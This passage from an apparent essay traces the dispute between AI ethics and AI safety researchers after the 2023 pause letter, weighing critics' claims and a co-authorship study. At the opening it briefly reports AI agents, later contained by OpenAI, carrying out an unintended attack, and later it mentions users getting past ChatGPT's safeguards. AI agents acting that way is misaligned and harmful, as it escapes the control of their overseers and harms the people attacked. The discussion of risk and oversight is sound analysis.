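The incident still falls far short of the loss of control of our civilization that the drafters asked about. OpenAI moved to contain the agents after finding that they were probably responsible. The attack makes the early steps of Carlsmith's argument more believable, since it shows capable systems doing what nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence for his last step, in which people lose control permanently.

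METR's measurements don't supply the missing probability either. According to Prospect, the estimate above 10% that Hinton defended on Newsnight came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. It is Hubinger's judgment, and no existing test could confirm it. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is. Prospect's essayist thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate more than the numbers, but a criticism of the framing doesn't provide that rough idea.

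### What do the objectors say now?

Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) restates the charge of hype at length. According to El País, they argue that AI isn't really intelligent, makes more mistakes than its promoters admit, depends on thousands of remote workers, and gives us no reason to expect an apocalypse. The first three points can be true without supporting the fourth. A system that makes frequent mistakes may be harder to control, and the labor of data workers in Nairobi has no bearing on what an agent does after its training.

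Bender has kept to this view through the events of 2026. In November she told El Español that people who say AI will kill us and people who say it will solve all our problems are telling the same story. Both assume that someone has built all-powerful machines or is about to, which she calls a fantasy that helps companies sell their products. She is right that both groups expect very powerful AI, but that doesn't make the expectation false, and the evidence on software and the July attack doesn't depend on any AI being all-powerful.

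Gebru is just as firm. In a podcast interview published on 5 November, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she complained that when she tells journalists "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows. She thinks they should put the question to those who say the gods are coming. This is a fair rule for anyone who claims to have built such a machine, but it doesn't help as much with the pause letter, which warned about systems that laboratories might build next.

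Gebru also described asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He told her that AI could kill every human and climate change wouldn't. She thinks the warnings carry a hidden message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if anybody else does. She linked the latest alarm to the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defense contracts they want, then said the companies were now using the alarm as an excuse not to list. Both might be true at different times, but a theory that explains listing and not listing equally well is hard to test. In September, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she had similarly accused OpenAI of using advanced mathematics to impress laypeople with a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

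Mitchell has moved in a different direction. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, she and her colleagues rank AI systems by how much control people give them. At one end, a person decides what happens and the program only processes text. At the other, the program writes and runs new code without anyone's approval. They argue that the risks to people rise as systems are given more control, and that the most serious are safety risks, which can lead to deaths.

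Their argument doesn't depend on a digital mind, and it explains the Hugging Face attack much better than the idea that powerful AI is a sales pitch. They cite as a precedent a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People averted disaster by checking the report against other warning systems before anyone fired back.

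## How did the exchange harden the split between AI ethics and AI safety, and has it lasted?

Mitchell and her colleagues worried about people losing control of AI agents, which is the central concern of AI safety, yet people who follow the debate had long considered her an AI ethics researcher rather than an AI safety researcher. The two fields had been at odds for years before the pause letter. The letter and the counter-statement brought their disagreement to a far larger audience, but it is much harder to show that they changed how researchers in the two fields worked together.

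### The quarrel before the letter

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng dismissed worries about future AI as no more urgent than overpopulation on Mars. A year later Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times that "hand-wringing" over an existential threat from AI was a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into their systems. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) places both in a "presentist" faction, which wanted attention for existing AI. He calls their opponents "futurists" and gives the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as an example of the activists who had provoked a backlash.

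Baum's factions only partly match AI ethics and AI safety. Many of his presentists were computer scientists who wanted to build working systems and feared that talk of superintelligence would make them less respectable. They shared little with Crawford except impatience with the futurists. By 2023, some of the best-known people dismissing the danger of extinction were also among the AI industry's harshest critics.

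Baum noticed an irony on the futurist side too. If someone opposes racial bias because she values all lives equally, and she extends that principle to everyone who will ever live, she may decide that racial bias today matters less than AI's effects on the distant future.

Several researchers had tried to reconcile the two camps before the letter. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division a mistake. It argued that policies and partnerships set up now would affect what happened later, and that researchers working on immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasts. *Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The two sides' shared support for watermarking in March 2023 was such an agreement, though neither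 side treated it as one.

Relations had worsened by August 2022, when Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, wrote in Vox that the two camps sometimes disliked each other intensely. One camp studied problems such as software that denies a woman the credit limit it would give an equally qualified man. The other feared that methods of overseeing AI would stop working as it became more powerful. Piper contrasted AI with climate change, where people who worry about present damage get along better with those who worry about the worst outcomes. One reason may be that cutting emissions helps with both, while nobody had a remedy for AI that would obviously address both biased lending and the dangers of superintelligence.

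Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert and a newcomer to the field, reached the same conclusion. In November 2022, five months into a year's leave at OpenAI, he told an effective altruism club in Texas that AI ethics and AI alignment were "two communities that despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python (*My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). By "alignment" he meant the people who mainly fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone. He added that people in AI ethics were almost all on the political left, while those in alignment were often centrists or libertarians.

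Aaronson was joking and offered no figures. But Häggström recounts that only months earlier Aaronson had believed the fields were more or less the same, so the hostility must have been easy to notice.

Gebru (2022) expressed some of it at the end of that month in a Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and accused it of driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems. The timing helped her because FTX, the cryptocurrency company of the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just collapsed. Aaronson had meant to enter his thoughts on AI safety in an essay contest run by an FTX fund, and told his audience that the fund no longer existed.

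The charge that AI safety served a suspect ideology was four months old when FLI published the pause letter, and the distraction claim was more than six years old. Proposals for an alliance also predated the letter. In December 2022, users were already getting around ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain racist slurs and instructions for making drugs. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared murderous AI should "get on the same side right away", because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems. His argument did not depend on a theory about the far future, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could check it.

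### From March to November 2023

On 31 March, the day of the counter-statement, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that the debate over AI's harms had split the technology industry into factions. It mentioned the letter alongside a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, who had written that stopping AI might require destroying a rogue data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter, because he thought it asked for too little, but readers might easily have thought that FLI was proposing airstrikes too.

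Other journalists divided the field in similar ways. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* was a guide to AI's "rival factions", though it warned that the groups were "fairly fluid". By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) was claiming that battles between factions lay behind almost all public statements about AI.

Geoffrey Hinton offended the objectors more than most signatories did, although he had not signed the pause letter either, thinking that the Chinese would carry on if Americans stopped. He left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. When an interviewer asked whether he wished he had stood behind earlier critics such as Gebru, Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. He also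 said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

Extinction is worse than discrimination, so Hinton was right if he meant only to compare the worst that could happen. But the interviewer had asked about loyalty to colleagues, and Gebru had raised her concerns while she still worked at Google and lost her job as a result. Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a powerful position there, especially after Gebru's departure, and called it "a privilege" that he could jump past present harms (Fortune, 2023; also carried by Courthouse News).

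Hinton later gave Rolling Stone a fuller answer. He still thought replacement by a smarter digital intelligence was the more serious threat, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison in their paper on TESCREAL but left out its last 14 words, which contained this concession. He calls the cut malicious. He can't know their motive, but he is right that the missing words change the meaning, because without them Hinton seems to be telling people to worry about something other than bias and discrimination.

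At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

This statement fitted the objectors' theory much better than the pause letter had. The leaders of the biggest AI companies hadn't signed the March letter, as Semafor noted, and it would have interrupted their work. In May they signed a warning about their own technology that didn't ask them to stop anything. Anyone who already suspected that fear of AI was good for business could now cite it. The *Nature* editorial and Hanna and Bender's article appeared over the following months.

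The next big public event, the Munk Debate in June, had two sides and no place for a third position. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI posed an existential threat, and Yann LeCun of Meta and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) argued against them. Häggström finds the pairing of LeCun and Melanie Mitchell awkward, because he classes Mitchell with AI ethics and LeCun with the "accelerationists", whose main fear is that regulation will slow AI down.

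In July Bender rejected the idea of a split in an essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, because in her view the two fields had never been one. Her history is sound, since the people who study discrimination by software did not break away from those who study superintelligence. But she also dismissed the other field's work so completely that her essay is very unlikely to have brought the two closer.

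By autumn the dispute was also about who was included in discussions of AI policy. Just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter to the prime minister. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalized the workers and communities whom AI affects most. The counter-statement had called for those people to have a say, but few of them were present at the summit seven months later.

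### How a disagreement turned into two teams

Someone can believe that AI harms people today, that future systems might escape control, that companies exaggerate what their products do, and that governments should slow them down. These are four separate questions, so yes-or-no answers alone allow 16 possible positions. Alan Winfield, who signed the pause letter but shared several of the objectors' complaints, held a position that neither camp would consider typical.

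Political scientists use the term "ideological sorting" for the process that squeezes so many positions into two. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, open with the pause letter and its critics as an example. When people's opinions line up neatly with their group, outsiders find it easier to stereotype them. There are also fewer "surprising validators", people who tell their own side that the other side has a point. Bristow and colleagues set out the two stereotypes, which they then argue against:

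| Question | AI ethics in caricature | AI safety in caricature |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | Social harms, such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers | Human extinction, caused by an AI with the wrong goals |
| What is the root of it? | Prejudice and unequal power in society | The difficulty of specifying what people want in code |
| Is the excitement about recent AI justified? | No | Yes |
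| How far can developers steer the outcome? | Far enough to be responsible for it | Only partly, because competition and geopolitics constrain them |

The usual terms deepen the division between the two camps. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can make the people who study it sound shortsighted, though it will probably last a long time. Calling the dangers of uncontrollable AI "long-term" makes the other camp sound farsighted, and the term may be wrong if such AI could do serious damage within a decade. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction suggests that it isn't a safety problem when police wrongly arrest someone because of faulty software.

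The caricatures of the two sides don't fit real people well. Tegmark's institute wanted audits of biased credit scoring, and Mitchell thinks uncontrolled agents could get people killed. But Bristow and colleagues identify a real disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. The AI safety side thinks people will eventually be able to build AI that could do this if the technology keeps advancing. The AI ethics side considers this extremely unlikely, or even impossible, for the foreseeable future.

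That disagreement affects both budgets and whether each side believes the other is sincere. A researcher who is sure that no AI could escape control must find another reason why intelligent people keep warning about it, and may settle on money or ideology. A researcher who thinks the danger is obvious has the same trouble explaining why colleagues laugh at it. Each then starts to explain why the other side believes what it does instead of answering its arguments.

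Häggström finds the arguments against existential risk so consistently weak that he looks for psychological reasons why people make them. He suggests that people who begin every talk with a joke about the Terminator may come to believe that the danger is silly. He also thinks that someone used to seeing every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may struggle with the idea of a disaster that kills everybody alike. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay, and these explanations, like the charge of longtermism, don't settle who is right.

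The essay by Bristow and colleagues contains an unintended sign of how bad relations between AI ethics and AI safety had become by September 2024. They withheld some of their references because of the "sensitivity of the topic", and they did not name the people they thanked for commenting on drafts, although academics usually like to be credited.

Their account is limited evidence. They drew heavily on newspapers, blogs and social media, where angry people write more than contented ones. They believe that only a minority opposes bridging the divide, but they give no count. Their conference abstract describes a "widespread basis of goodwill" between the communities, but this is harder to accept because they did not feel free to name the people they thanked.

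### Who told whom to be quiet?

Häggström found that people in AI ethics had made nearly all the demands for the other camp to keep quiet, though he had expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention. From AI safety he found little beyond an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. AI safety researchers who complained to him about AI ethics were frustrated that people in that field wanted them to stop talking. They almost never complained about the research itself.

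This is plausible, and *Nature*'s "stop talking" headline is an obvious example. But Häggström didn't count the calls, and he openly says he sympathizes more with AI safety, so his conversations are an unreliable sample. The side that ministers already listen to also has less reason to ask for silence, because it can ignore the other side.

One of the main complaints among AI ethics researchers is that they are ignored. Bristow and colleagues report that AI safety advocates have dismissed these researchers' subjects as "pet issues", or as a fight over status. Some of the researchers suffered professionally for raising such issues, often at companies that later spent heavily on the concerns of AI safety, or at least talked about them. The researchers also think AI safety has been better at recruiting students and at getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. All this could have much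 the same effect as telling them to be quiet, even though it doesn't amount to that.

AI safety researchers also object that critics call their work fearmongering, a fetish or a pseudo-religion instead of answering it. They say they have faced social and professional punishment for raising concerns in good faith.

The complaint about money is the easiest to check, though nobody has checked it properly. Buterin's gift to FLI was about 600 times as large as the grant DAIR received from the Ford Foundation in 2023. But both gifts are unusual, and a fair comparison would need funding totals for the two fields, including university posts and company teams. Some people in AI safety deny that there is any imbalance.

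Häggström made one proposal that might help. He still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety, but he is less keen to use it in public, because it brings in future generations unnecessarily when the claim is that AI could kill people alive today. It might even persuade people that there is no hurry.

Torres's distrust is another obstacle to his attempt at an alliance. Torres thinks AI safety advocates will join the accelerationists as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström once found this absurd but now grants there are some signs of it, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed the May statement and kept racing. A call for a pause gives a critic like Torres no reason to trust the people making it if they still hope to reach superintelligence later.

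### Do the two fields work together?

Researchers' publications offer a check on these claims because they show who has worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to discard papers on other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

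They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. They classified papers scoring 1 as pure safety, those scoring 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors by combining their papers' scores, and limited the author network to people with at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
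| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. The overall figure is higher than both because each cross-field link counts in both groups' figures but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are internal.

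The arithmetic works out only if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author, and the corresponding figures for the network of papers fit together in the same way. The 83.1% therefore describes only links between specialists, and leaves out the 51% of people in the network who do some work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller are right that the specialists keep apart. If the 2,236 specialists had chosen co-authors without regard to field, and all had equally many, only about half of their links would have been within their own field.

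The label "mixed" may be too generous, because a single term from the other list is enough to qualify. Someone who has written nine papers on biased software and mentioned one safety topic in a tenth does little to connect the two sides. The share of people who belong to both is probably somewhere between almost none and half.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely co-authorship connects the two groups. They found that 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics specialists are linked within five steps, where each step goes from one person to a co-author. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random on the same network, the figure was 21.5%. The groups are therefore less connected than they would be by chance, but not enormously so.

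Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection is "exceedingly fragile" is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two fields, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of it therefore comes from a few prolific people being central to the whole network, not from a few people linking the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the top 100 authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also fell to zero in both of their randomized networks.

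They left out preprints and journals, although AI safety researchers publish a good deal outside conferences. They didn't compare the result with other neighboring fields either. Specialists in translation and in computer vision may also write mostly with people in their own field, without disliking each other.

Most important for the pause letter, the study combines all the years from 2020 to 2025. If the 2023 exchange had driven researchers apart, collaboration between the fields would probably have fallen afterwards, or at least grown more slowly than before. Someone could test this by calculating the same percentages for each year, allowing for the time papers take to appear. Without those yearly figures, the study is good evidence that specialists are separate, but it can't show when they separated.

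Roytburg and Miller mention the letter once, citing "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence that AI safety and AI ethics share a critique of unchecked AI development. But they also cite the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, by researchers who publicly objected to the letter.

### Did the letter cause the split?

Crawford was pursuing this quarrel in 2016 and Aaronson was joking about it in 2022, so the 2023 letter can't have caused it. Bristow and colleagues write that the exchange brought "broader attention" to existing tensions, and the evidence doesn't clearly support a stronger claim.

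Still, the letter probably made some things worse. People who signed it couldn't show that they agreed about the companies but disagreed about digital minds. Struckman and Kupiec found that many signatories had mixed views, but the public saw only their names. The footnote also gave the objectors a personal grievance. They had disagreed with FLI before March 2023, but afterwards they could also say that FLI had used their own work against them. The counter-statement had a similar effect on the other side, since it attributed a "dangerous ideology" to an organization whose letter thousands of the objectors' colleagues had just signed.

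These effects are hard to separate from those of other events that spring. GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter, Hinton left Google five weeks after it, and the extinction statement followed within a month of his departure. Without FLI's letter, the extinction statement would probably have started a similar fight, with more reason for suspicion because the companies' leaders had signed it. The letter started the public quarrel about two months earlier and determined who first took part in it.

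### What people have signed since

The split did not harden completely, since organizations from the two sides could still sign a letter together. In October 2023, within seven months of the pause letter, FLI published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organization that had started by campaigning against biased algorithms in criminal justice. They asked American lawmakers to deal with both present harms and emerging threats from AI. Encode Justice wasn't one of the objectors, so this did not reconcile FLI with them, but Encode Justice's members cared about many of the same harms and were evidently willing to work with FLI.

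Bristow and colleagues give further examples of cooperation, including open letters on bringing general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act, on restricting deepfakes made without consent, and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. Researchers testing whether a model is racist need the same protection as those testing whether it could help to build a weapon. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement in 2021, and it works better for specific rules like these than for a statement about what the danger is.

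Scholars from both fields have also worked together on a larger scale. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio led, lists among its many authors Emma Strubell, whose estimate of training emissions the parrots paper had used; Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote one of the AI safety papers in the pause letter's footnote; and Deborah Raji, known for her work on auditing biased systems. Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. This one has a section on bias, but their objection shows that including researchers from both fields doesn't settle how much space each danger should get.

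FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, was a harder test because its title named the danger. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. FLI seems to have learned from 2023, since the short introduction mentioned economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and civil liberties before extinction. Requiring public support also partly met the objectors' demand that the decision shouldn't belong to the laboratories and their chosen experts. Hinton, who hadn't signed the pause letter, signed this time. So did public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, which suggests that the old division between two groups of academics mattered less to the general public than to the academics themselves.

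Bender and Gebru would still have had reason to refuse, because the request, as in 2023, came with claims about superhuman machines that they reject. Mitchell's position is easier to reconcile with a ban, because she had argued eight months earlier that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents.

FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 moved closer to the objectors' position, since an artist or a gig worker could share its complaint that machines are replacing people in more and more roles. It is unclear whether it persuaded Dori-Hacohen or any of the counter-statement's four authors. Gebru in particular distrusts the wider movement because of its money and ideology, which new wording can't change, and in September 2026 she was still accusing AI companies of promoting a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

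Laura Weidinger, the lead author of the DeepMind survey cited in the pause letter's footnote, supported another joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Her survey had left out superintelligence, so her support is a small sign that people known for studying present harms can join a campaign about the most advanced systems. But she had never publicly objected to the pause letter, and her co-author Zachary Kenton had signed it in 2023.
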